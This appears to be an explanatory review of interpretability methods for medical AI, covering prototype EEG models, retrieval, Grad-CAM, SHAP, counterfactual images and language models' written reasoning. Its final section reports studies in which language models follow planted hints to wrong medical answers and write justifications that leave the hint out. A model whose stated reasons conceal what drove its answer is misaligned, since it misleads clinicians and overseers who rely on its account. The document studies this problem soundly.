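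A clinical test followed in November 2026. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, used breast ultrasound images from three collections. Specialists had described each lesion with six groups of terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, such as its margin and orientation. The team replaced the models' predicted terms with the specialists' and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct diagnosis. The result of a set of corrections is:

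loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that backfire, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that help. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 0.50. The first has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15, so it ends at 0.40. The second has a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.08, so it ends at 0.44. The second model looks safer but is less useful to a radiologist. Low harm alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that ignored every correction would have a harm of zero.

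Lai and colleagues compared models trained to do well on average after corrections with models trained to limit the worst result. From the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons but reduced the benefit by more, so the corrected diagnoses were worse. Worst-case training is not the worse method overall, though, because before any corrections those models ranked lesions slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.869 in one collection. The experiment treated the specialists' terms as correct, but a busy radiologist will sometimes replace a correct finding with a wrong one. A hospital buying a model because clinicians can correct it should ask how much corrections improve its diagnoses, as well as how often they make them worse.

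### Prototype models

A prototype model bases its output on how closely a new case resembles a set of reference cases. In many image models, each prototype is part of an image, such as the edge of a breast mass, and the model compares it with parts of the new image. A prototype can also be a whole recording, as in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which used electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

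Doctors use EEG to monitor critically ill patients because seizures are common in those with reduced consciousness, and every further hour of seizures raises the risk of disability or death. Other abnormal patterns may also be harmful. The model sorts recordings into six classes: seizures, two kinds of repeated sharp discharge, two kinds of rhythmic slow wave, and everything else. In each pair, one kind affects mainly one side of the brain and the other affects both. Experts find these classes hard to tell apart, and two raters agreed only 52% of the time on average, so the team treated the majority vote as correct.

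The model works in four steps:

1. A neural network reduces a 50-second recording to 1,275 numbers.
2. The model measures how similar these numbers are to those of each of 45 prototypes.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that links the prototype to a class.
4. It adds up the results for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

Every prototype is a real training recording that at least 20 experts labelled. Thirty prototypes each represent a single class, and the other 15 each fall between two classes because the patterns blend into one another. A clinician can use this information because one-sided discharges that resemble a seizure may need stronger treatment than slower ones.

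In one example from the team's software, the three displayed prototypes have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 to the patient's recording, and weights of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions to the predicted class of 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417. The least similar prototype contributed the most because it had the largest weight, so a clinician who looked only at the best match would have missed the largest contribution.

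A clinician at the bedside can compare the patient's recording with a prototype and decide whether the resemblance is medically relevant. If the prototype shows regular discharges and the patient's recording shows only muscle movement, the clinician has a good reason to reject the output.

The clinician cannot check how the network measures similarity. Barnett and colleagues call the explanations perfectly faithful because the model calculates its output from the prototypes. But they also say that the explanations show only the last steps of the calculation, and that the clinician has to guess how much the height or spacing of the waves counted. The network could match two recordings because of electrical noise, while the clinician wrongly attributes the match to a resemblance in the brain waves.

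### The EEG reader study

The team also tested the system with health workers. Thirteen received an invitation, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. The team chose at random who had the assistance first, changed the order of the recordings between sessions, and gave no feedback.

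With assistance, the readers saw the patient's recording, one similar prototype, and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes. Their mean accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. They recognised 65% of seizures with assistance and 45% without it. Their average decision time rose from 25 to 32 seconds.

An earlier version of the article, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, gives the results for each reader. All eight improved, but by very different amounts. One reader's accuracy rose from 41% to 80%, while that of the reader who was most accurate without help rose from 56% to 67%.

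This is good evidence that the whole system helped non-experts, but much weaker evidence that the prototypes did. Every assisted reader also saw a bar chart of the probabilities, and someone who chose the tallest bar each time might have improved just as much. A third session with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. An average over all recordings also does not show whether the prototypes helped readers reject the model's wrong outputs, which is the main task of a qualified reviewer.

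The recordings were also easier than those in a normal intensive care unit. The team had selected ones on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class. It is unclear whether a prototype would settle the harder recordings that experts dispute or just make one answer look more certain. The readers' comments suggest that the matching was not always convincing. One wanted more varied prototypes, and another thought that the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings.

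### Similar-case retrieval

A hospital that already has an opaque model can add reference cases without rebuilding the model. Retrieval software takes the numbers that the network calculates for the new patient, compares them with those for an archive of past patients, and displays the cases with the closest numbers, along with their confirmed diagnoses. For the 71-year-old man, the physician might see "pneumonia, 82%" beside five archived X-rays, four from patients who had pneumonia and one from a patient with heart failure.

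On the screen, retrieved cases can look just like the prototypes in a prototype model, but they don't affect the output. The network produced the man's 82% before the search began, so deleting a retrieved case from the archive would not change it. Deleting a prototype can change a prototype model's output, because the prototype is part of the sum that produces it.

The closest case may not share the features that mattered most to the output. A simple search gives every internal number equal importance, but the last stage of the network may depend heavily on a few of them. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, and only the second affects the output. The new patient has the values 0.5 and 0.9. One archived patient has 0.5 and 0.6, a distance of 0.3 from the new patient, and another has 0.9 and 0.9, a distance of 0.4. The search displays the first archived patient, who is closer,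 although the network would give the new patient and the second archived patient identical outputs.

A physician and a network may judge two X-rays similar for different reasons. The physician may see a white patch in the right lower lung in both, while the network places them close together because they came from the same scanner. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained could have made this mistake, since image networks can recognise a hospital almost perfectly. Retrieved cases from one hospital, most of them with pneumonia, would then seem to confirm an output that the network had based on the hospital.

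Retrieval is still useful if the physician treats the retrieved cases as further evidence about the patient and not as the reason for the output. Close matches with several different diagnoses are a warning that the man's case is difficult. The physician can also check the matches for features he lacks.

How well this works depends on the network. For each test recording, Barnett and colleagues found the ten others closest to it in the network's numbers. In SPaRCNet, an opaque EEG model, an average of 65% of these neighbours belonged to the same class as the recording, compared with 71% in the prototype model. For seizures the figures were only 23% and 31%, so a clinician who looked up a seizure in the opaque model would see about two seizures among ten similar cases. Seizures were rare in the data, so there were fewer to find, but a real archive would have the same problem with any rare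 and dangerous condition. A dermatology experiment, discussed later, tested whether retrieved cases improve clinicians' decisions.

### Accuracy and clinical use

The table compares each design with an opaque model on the same task. The pneumonia figures come from the study by Caruana and colleagues.

| Design | Task | AUROC of this design | AUROC of the opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Predicting death from pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.849 |
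| Concept bottleneck (Rafferty and colleagues) | Six chest X-ray labels | 0.797 | 0.683 |
| Prototype model (Barnett and colleagues) | Six EEG classes | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Similar-case retrieval | Any | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Additive models do not always perform best. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive one 0.900, which the study describes as a real loss in performance. Its data also suggest that post hoc curves for an accurate opaque model can reveal almost as much as the additive model does. The mathematical support for this is strongest when the inputs are independent, but a patient's laboratory values and vital signs rarely are.

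The chest X-ray model's lead is surprisingly large, and the way the team labelled the data may partly explain it. The team used lists of phrases to extract the labels for both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports. Two of the 11 findings are "infection" and "pneumonitis", which are closer to a diagnosis of pneumonia than to something visible on an X-ray. The concept model also learned from the findings, whereas the opaque network had only the images and the final labels. The opaque network's AUROC of 0.683 is low, and a stronger one might have matched the concept model.

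In the EEG comparison, the prototype model used 50 seconds of each recording, while SPaRCNet was designed for 10, so the additional data may account for some of the difference. The prototype model's lead is also less certain than the article's very small p-values suggest, because many recordings came from the same patients. When Barnett and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of patients rather than individual recordings, the prototype model had the higher overall AUROC in only 77% of the samples. At another hospital, its AUROC was 0.85. Still, these results make it unlikely that using prototypes reduced accuracy much on this task.

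All of these comparisons used stored data. AICare, a system that has reached hospitals, follows none of the four designs. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was developed over six years with kidney specialists and obstetricians. These clinicians rejected models that gave only a single risk score because they wanted to see how the patient's condition had changed. Most point scores share this weakness because they use one value for each input. The developers considered simpler tree-based models but chose a neural network that tracks the patient from visit to visit. AICare displays the risk over time, an importance score for each input and a summary written by a language model.

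In a test with 16 clinicians, AICare reduced their mental workload and made them more confident, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. The clinicians could compare its importance scores with what they knew about the patient, but they could not add the scores up to get the risk, as they could with an additive model.

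## Can heat maps and feature scores show why an opaque model decided?

When a hospital can't replace an opaque model with an additive or prototype model, the developer usually adds heat maps or feature scores. Other methods alter the image until the output changes, or examine the numbers inside the network. Some of these methods are much more useful for auditing a model than for checking one patient's output.

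### How Grad-CAM colours an image

The best-known heat map method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, layer after layer. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. The network learns these patterns in training, and they have no names.

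For the 71-year-old man's X-ray and the output "pneumonia", Grad-CAM works in five steps:

1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and records the feature maps and the pneumonia score, which the network later converts into a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map. This average is the map's weight, which is positive if the pattern raises the score and negative if it lowers it.
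4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero.
5. It stretches the resulting grid over the X-ray and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

In symbols, with y for the pneumonia score, Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z for the number of cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

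Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. In the cell over the right lower lung, their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In a cell over the heart, their values are 1 and 3, so the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4. The method sets negative totals to zero, so this cell stays uncoloured.

A red region therefore marks where the network found patterns that raise the pneumonia score. The map doesn't show evidence against pneumonia, because step 4 removes that evidence. The colours usually run from the weakest to the strongest cell in each image, so the map for an output of 5% can look as red as the map for 82%. The map is also coarse. One network from 2026 had a grid of 10 × 10 cells, so each cell would span roughly 4 cm of a man's chest.

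### Why a location is not a reason

Suppose the map for the 71-year-old is red over the right lower lung. The network could have responded to fluid in the air spaces, an old scar, a fold of skin, or the brightness of that part of the image. Any of these would produce a red patch in the same place, but only the fluid is a good reason to suspect pneumonia.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM locates the cat in a photograph, but the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than some other cat. To address this, they combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, which draws fine detail. The combined picture, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes and pointed ears. Later tests gave reason to doubt this explanation, although it looked much better than the coarse map.

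A heat map also provides no independent check on the output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain why in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* for a common design in which the network averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum. Before negative totals are set to zero, the average value in the heat map equals the network's score, apart from a constant, so the map only spreads the score over the image. A false alarm with a high score must therefore produce strong heat somewhere, and that heat may well lie in the lungs.

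### The early tests of heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights (the settings it had learned) with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained the network should change completely. In another test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. They compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a scan stayed the same, it could not have been about the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

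Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which colour each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the score, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model. The sharp detail that made Guided Grad-CAM so convincing could therefore have come mostly from the photograph. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, although the underlying values had changed, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted maps from a partly randomised model.

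The general warning is better supported than the verdicts on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the random-weight test depends on the images used. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, so the map may still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

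Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) brought these tests to medicine in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They applied eight methods to networks trained on 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, and asked four questions:

- Does the map match the area that experts marked?
- Does it change when the network's weights are random?
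- Does it stay similar when the same type of network is trained again?
- Does it stay similar when a different type of network is trained on the same data?

Every method failed at least one test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the marked area, the eight methods scored 0.02 to 0.22 for pneumothorax, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.40. For pneumonia they scored 0.16 to 0.52, against 0.60 for a network trained to draw boxes around it. The team also averaged the experts' markings from the other X-rays into a single map and used it for every patient. Although this map contained no information about the individual patient, it matched or beat most of the methods.

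XRAI, a method that scores whole regions instead of pixels, matched the marked areas best but changed too little when the weights were random. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both passed the random-weight test on both datasets. The result for Guided Backpropagation contradicts the earlier one, which again suggests that these results depend on the images and on how a test defines a pass. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM maps from two training runs of the same type of network had less than half the maximum similarity. The two networks may have used different evidence, as Arun and colleagues partly concede, so this is not necessarily a fault of Grad-CAM. Even so, a hospital's maps could change after a software update that leaves accuracy the same.

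In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on ten conditions and found that the maps consistently did worse than radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *Beyond Diagnosis*, by Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), reports that two radiologists outlined each finding on 668 X-rays from 500 Stanford patients, and three others marked the same X-rays separately. A hit meant that the most representative point from the heat map or radiologist fell inside the outline. Averaged over nine findings, the radiologists hit 80.1% of the time and Grad-CAM 59.9%.

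A low hit rate may mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that it faithfully shows the network relying on something outside the disease, such as a chest tube. This comparison cannot distinguish the two. A hit is ambiguous too. Gosai and colleagues gave GPT-4, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, an image divided into a grid and asked it to choose the square where a stated finding was most prominent. It was right for 89.1% of enlarged hearts, but mainly because it kept choosing the centre of the image, where the heart usually is. Hit rates are therefore a reasonable measure of how well a map directs a reviewer to the disease, but they don't reliably show whether the map reflects what the network used.

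### Do heat maps work better with current models?

Developers increasingly use vision transformers instead of the older networks in these early tests. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how each patch relates to the others. Chapagai and colleagues trained one transformer and one convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked at Stanford, the hottest point was a hit for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because the mix of findings is different, but the gap between the networks and the radiologists has not closed.

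The study's main question matters more to a reviewer. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. Could the heat maps identify them? The team calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of an X-ray and contains 93% of the heat, the concentration is 1.55. A map with evenly spread heat would score 1. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. A physician looking for obviously misplaced heat would almost never have found it, even though about half or more of the flags were wrong.

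The team then compared this measure with the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was above the cut-off. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from false ones.

| Hospital | Concentration of the heat map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

These results are for the convolutional network. For the transformer, concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites. Adding the heat map measure to two measures of confidence in an error detector fitted on NIH data raised the AUROC by at most about 0.01 for either network, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

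Adding the heat maps made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong than other flags at the same confidence, so the detector counted concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Keeping the more confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

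This study is good evidence against using a heat map as an automatic alarm, but its check was cruder than a radiologist's. A radiologist can see whether the colour lies on a suspicious shadow or on healthy lung, whereas the study's measure counts both as "in the chest". The study had no human readers. The NIH labels also came from written reports, so some of the false alarms in the NIH data may have been real findings.

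Heat maps may not help reviewers catch missed disease. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs was 0.8%, compared with 42% at the NIH, because the cut-offs did not suit the new hospital. A display that draws maps only for flagged findings would have shown no map of the fluid for nearly all of these patients. Adjusting the cut-offs on local cases would fix the problem much more directly.

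There is no single agreed version of Grad-CAM for transformers. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so developers must choose which internal layer to use and how to turn its numbers back into a picture. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to these models and found that they often didn't state these choices. A hospital that buys a transformer "with Grad-CAM" should therefore ask which version it is getting.

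Other recent results are mixed. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. These ratings are very poor, even allowing for the paper's promotion of a rival method. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave the maps of a chest X-ray model 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. However, all 100 maps came from correct outputs, and the clinicians might have rated maps of wrong outputs just as highly.

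A model trained to locate disease is the better choice for showing a reviewer where it is. Arun and colleagues recommended this, and *CLARiTy* (2025) supports it for transformers. Its model drew boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the experts' boxes for 15% to 23% of lung nodules, depending on image resolution, compared with at most 1.3% for the other published methods. These rates are still low for small lesions. A box also shows the radiologist only where to look, and does not explain how another model reached its diagnosis.

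In case review, a heat map is best treated as a pointer to a place to examine. A reviewer would have good reason to distrust an output if the heat fell on a side marker, but heat on the lung is not enough to justify trusting it. Heat maps are more useful in a model audit, because an auditor can look through hundreds of them for odd patterns and then test each suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues found that, for many findings, how concentrated the heat was differed between hospitals. An auditor could treat such a difference as a sign that the images had changed, but would need labelled cases to learn whether the outputs had become less reliable.

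### How SHAP divides a risk among the inputs

For laboratory values and vital signs, the most common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between a patient's predicted risk and an average risk as the winnings.

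Suppose a model estimates the 71-year-old's risk of dying from only two inputs, his age and his lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk depends on which inputs are known:

| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lactate only | 0.25 |
| Age only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.45 |

How much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.45 is due to lactate depends on the order in which the model learns the two values. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.25, or by 0.15. If it comes after age, it raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.45, or by 0.30. SHAP averages the two orders:

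lactate = (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225

age = (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125

The two scores add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.45 and 0.10. SHAP scores always add up this way, which makes the list look like the table of an additive model. But in an additive model, every patient with the same lactate gets the same contribution from it, and any joint effect of two inputs has its own row. Here, lactate and age together add 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.15 and 0.05), and SHAP splits this extra 0.15 equally between their scores. The physician can't see from the two scores that high lactate is much worse for an old patient, and couldn't use them to recalculate the risk if the lactate value were wrong.

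With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the scores from a sample. Some estimation methods give slightly different scores each time they are run.

### The choice of baseline

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from a set of comparison patients and averages the outputs. The 0.10 for "neither input known" in the example is therefore the average risk in the comparison group, and the scores account for the difference between that average and this man's risk.

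Suppose the first comparison group was all hospital patients, and a developer replaces it with patients in intensive care, whose average risk is 0.40. Many of them have higher lactate than he does, and most are younger. The predicted risk might then be 0.35 with only his lactate known and 0.48 with only his age known. It is still 0.45 with both, because neither the man nor the model has changed. The new scores are:

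lactate = [(0.35 − 0.40) + (0.45 − 0.48)] / 2 = −0.04

age = [(0.48 − 0.40) + (0.45 − 0.35)] / 2 = +0.09

Lactate is the main reason for his high risk in the first list but counts slightly in his favour in the second. Both lists are correct, since his lactate is high for a hospital patient and unremarkable for one in intensive care. But a physician who sees "lactate: −0.04" without knowing the comparison group could easily conclude that his lactate is nothing to worry about. A display of SHAP scores should therefore name the comparison group.

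### Correlated inputs

Correlated inputs create a further choice in how to assign feature scores. Suppose a model's software receives two blood values, lactate and bicarbonate, but the model uses lactate and ignores bicarbonate. Bicarbonate tends to fall when lactate rises. The average predicted risk is 0.10, and the man's lactate raises his to 0.30.

One version of SHAP ignores the known values when it fills in the missing ones. It gives lactate the full 0.20 and bicarbonate zero, which accurately describes the model. But to calculate these scores, the software feeds the model combinations that rarely occur, such as very high lactate with normal bicarbonate. If a model used both inputs, its scores would depend partly on how it handles these rare combinations.

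Another version fills in missing values with ones that fit the known values. If the man's bicarbonate perfectly predicted his lactate, the predicted risk would be 0.30 as soon as either value was known. Each input would then get 0.10, so a physician would read that bicarbonate was half the reason for an output, even though the model did not use it. This is the same kind of error as in Rudin's example of an explanation based on race. This version can be useful for finding which measurements carry information about patients' risk, but not for finding how the model calculated its output.

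### Why methods disagree about one patient

Two explanation methods can both work as intended and still explain the same output differently, because they measure different things. In the example with lactate and age, one method might add each input to an empty record, while another might remove each input from the complete record.

| Method | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Add the input to an empty record | 0.15 | 0.05 |
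| Remove the input from the full record | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 0.225 | 0.125 |

All three methods rank lactate first, but it looks three times as important as age in the first row and one and a half times as important in the second. The methods can disagree more than this. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.40 if either lactate or blood pressure is abnormal, and 0.10 otherwise. For a patient with both abnormalities, removing one input leaves the risk at 0.40, so the removal method gives both a score of zero. The method that adds one input to an empty record gives each 0.30, and SHAP gives each 0.15.

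Images raise the same problem, because something has to replace the hidden part. Chapagai and colleagues also tested SHAP and LIME. LIME hides random patches of an image and fits a simple weighted sum to the changes in the output. They had LIME replace hidden patches with a uniform value, while SHAP used 50 other X-rays as its comparison group. Grad-CAM hides nothing. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which maps were most concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

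*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, adds that all three methods can be unstable and sensitive to how the software prepares an image. A physician at the bedside has no way to decide which of two conflicting explanations is right. A hospital that displays only one method hides the conflict. An auditor can at least run several methods on the same patients and change the disputed inputs to see how the model's output changes.

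### A score is not a treatment effect

Lactate's score of 0.225 does not mean that lowering his lactate would reduce his risk of dying by 22.5 percentage points. Lactate is mostly a sign that his tissues lack oxygen. A treatment that restored his circulation would probably lower both his lactate and his risk, but one that only cleared lactate from his blood might lower the model's output without helping him. Age also has a score, although no treatment can change it.

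If a model had learned the asthma rule, SHAP would have accurately reflected the rule by giving asthma a negative score, but a physician could have mistaken that score for a fact about the disease.

Feature scores are therefore somewhat useful for reviewing a case. They can reveal a data error, for example when lactate dominates the list because someone typed 12 instead of 1.2, or show that the output rests on something the physician knows is irrelevant for this patient. They are a poor basis for deciding how much to trust an output whose reasons seem sensible, because the scores depend on choices that the screen rarely shows. In a model audit, scores from thousands of patients can show that a model relies heavily on a patient's race or on whether a doctor has ordered a certain test. The auditor should then change that input and rerun the model, since correlated inputs can make the scores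 hide a real dependence or suggest a false one.

### Altered images

A counterfactual image is a realistic copy of the patient's image, altered just enough to change the model's output. A generative model, a network trained to produce images, makes the alteration. If it turned the white patch in the man's lung into normal tissue and the output fell from 82% to 30%, the physician would learn more than from a red blob in the same place, because the copy shows what kind of change mattered. A counterfactual image can also reveal reasons that a heat map can't locate, such as colour balance, which affects the whole photograph.

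DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. They generated altered versions of skin images that raised or lowered each classifier's predicted likelihood of melanoma. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the medically meaningful differences. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also on undesirable ones, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image.

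The main strength of this audit is that the software and the dermatologists each did work the other could not. The software found changes that affected the classifier's output, and the dermatologists described them and judged whether they should affect it. A hospital could act on the result, for example by checking whether a new camera that renders colours differently changes the outputs.

One weakness of this method is that the generative model may change several features at once. If darker lesions in its training images also tended to have redder surroundings, it might alter both, even though the classifier responded to only one. An auditor can check for this by editing each feature separately. Each altered image also shows only one of many ways to change the output.

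These problems matter less in an audit, where a pattern has to recur across many images before anyone acts on it. Counterfactual images are harder to recommend for case review, because a physician with a single altered X-ray can't tell which of its differences changed the output. Someone could also mistake an artificial image of a patient's lung for a real one, so it would at least need a clear label.

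### Reading a model's internal features

The remaining methods look inside the network and try to identify the patterns it has learned. One uses concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An auditor chooses a concept, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, and collects images with and without it. The software records the network's internal numbers for both sets and finds the direction in which those numbers differ. It then calculates the share of many other images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output.

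Kim and colleagues applied this to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the model relied on the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave surprising importance to a type of aneurysm more typical of a higher grade. This was consistent with the model's known fault of often grading mild disease as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

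This method finds only concepts that someone thought to test. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers then name each feature by studying the images that activate it most. In *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) used this approach on chest X-rays and had a language model write radiology reports from the active features.

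The names researchers give to a model's internal features are guesses and can be wrong. A feature they call "pneumothorax" may respond to the chest tube used to treat it. A feature can also be active without affecting the output. To test for an effect, an auditor has to switch the feature off inside the network and see whether the output changes.

Unlike the findings in a concept bottleneck model, these internal features are not guaranteed to affect the diagnosis. The names given to them may also be wrong, so it is too early to show them to a physician reviewing a case as the reason for a patient's result. They are promising for model audit, particularly for finding shortcuts that nobody suspected.

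## Can a reviewer rely on the reasons a language model writes?

A large language model, a network trained to predict text, can write reasons for its answers in ordinary sentences. Given the 71-year-old man's record, it might answer "pneumonia" and add that his procalcitonin is high and his X-ray shows a white patch in the right lower lung. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the answer.

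A physician can treat a model's written reasons as a report of what produced its answer, or as an argument to check against the record and the medical literature. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" only because a colleague wrote "probable pneumonia" in the notes, but it cites the procalcitonin result and the X-ray as its reasons. Those reasons would be false as a report but could still be a good argument, because the physician can check both findings and decide whether they point to pneumonia. A faithful report might be a worse argument, since the colleague's note adds no new evidence.

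Researchers often rely on a language model's written reasons as a true account of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the chain of thought being such an account.

### Testing the reasons as a report

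Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if the written steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and they include every factor critical to the answer. The text does not have to describe every internal calculation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but less strictly, because the text can accurately report a model's bad reasoning.

To test these conditions, researchers change the question and watch what happens. A common test uses a hint:

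1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the written reasons mention the hint.

If the reasons do not mention it, they have left out something that changed the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, the models usually chose the hinted answer and justified it in writing, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

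These rates depend on the test. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. A low rate is good evidence that the reasons leave things out, but a high rate is weaker evidence that they are complete, because the test covers only one factor, the hint that the researchers added. Some researchers argue that hint tests can make reasons look less faithful than they are.

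### Results on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the team added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases.

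Unsurprisingly, a model trained to follow instructions accepts a statement that option B is correct. Leaving that statement out of the explanation is a bigger problem for a reviewer, who would then see a medical justification for a wrong answer with no sign of where the answer came from. Claude mentioned the statement about half the time, which would at least have warned the reviewer, but it chose the wrong option about as often as the other models.

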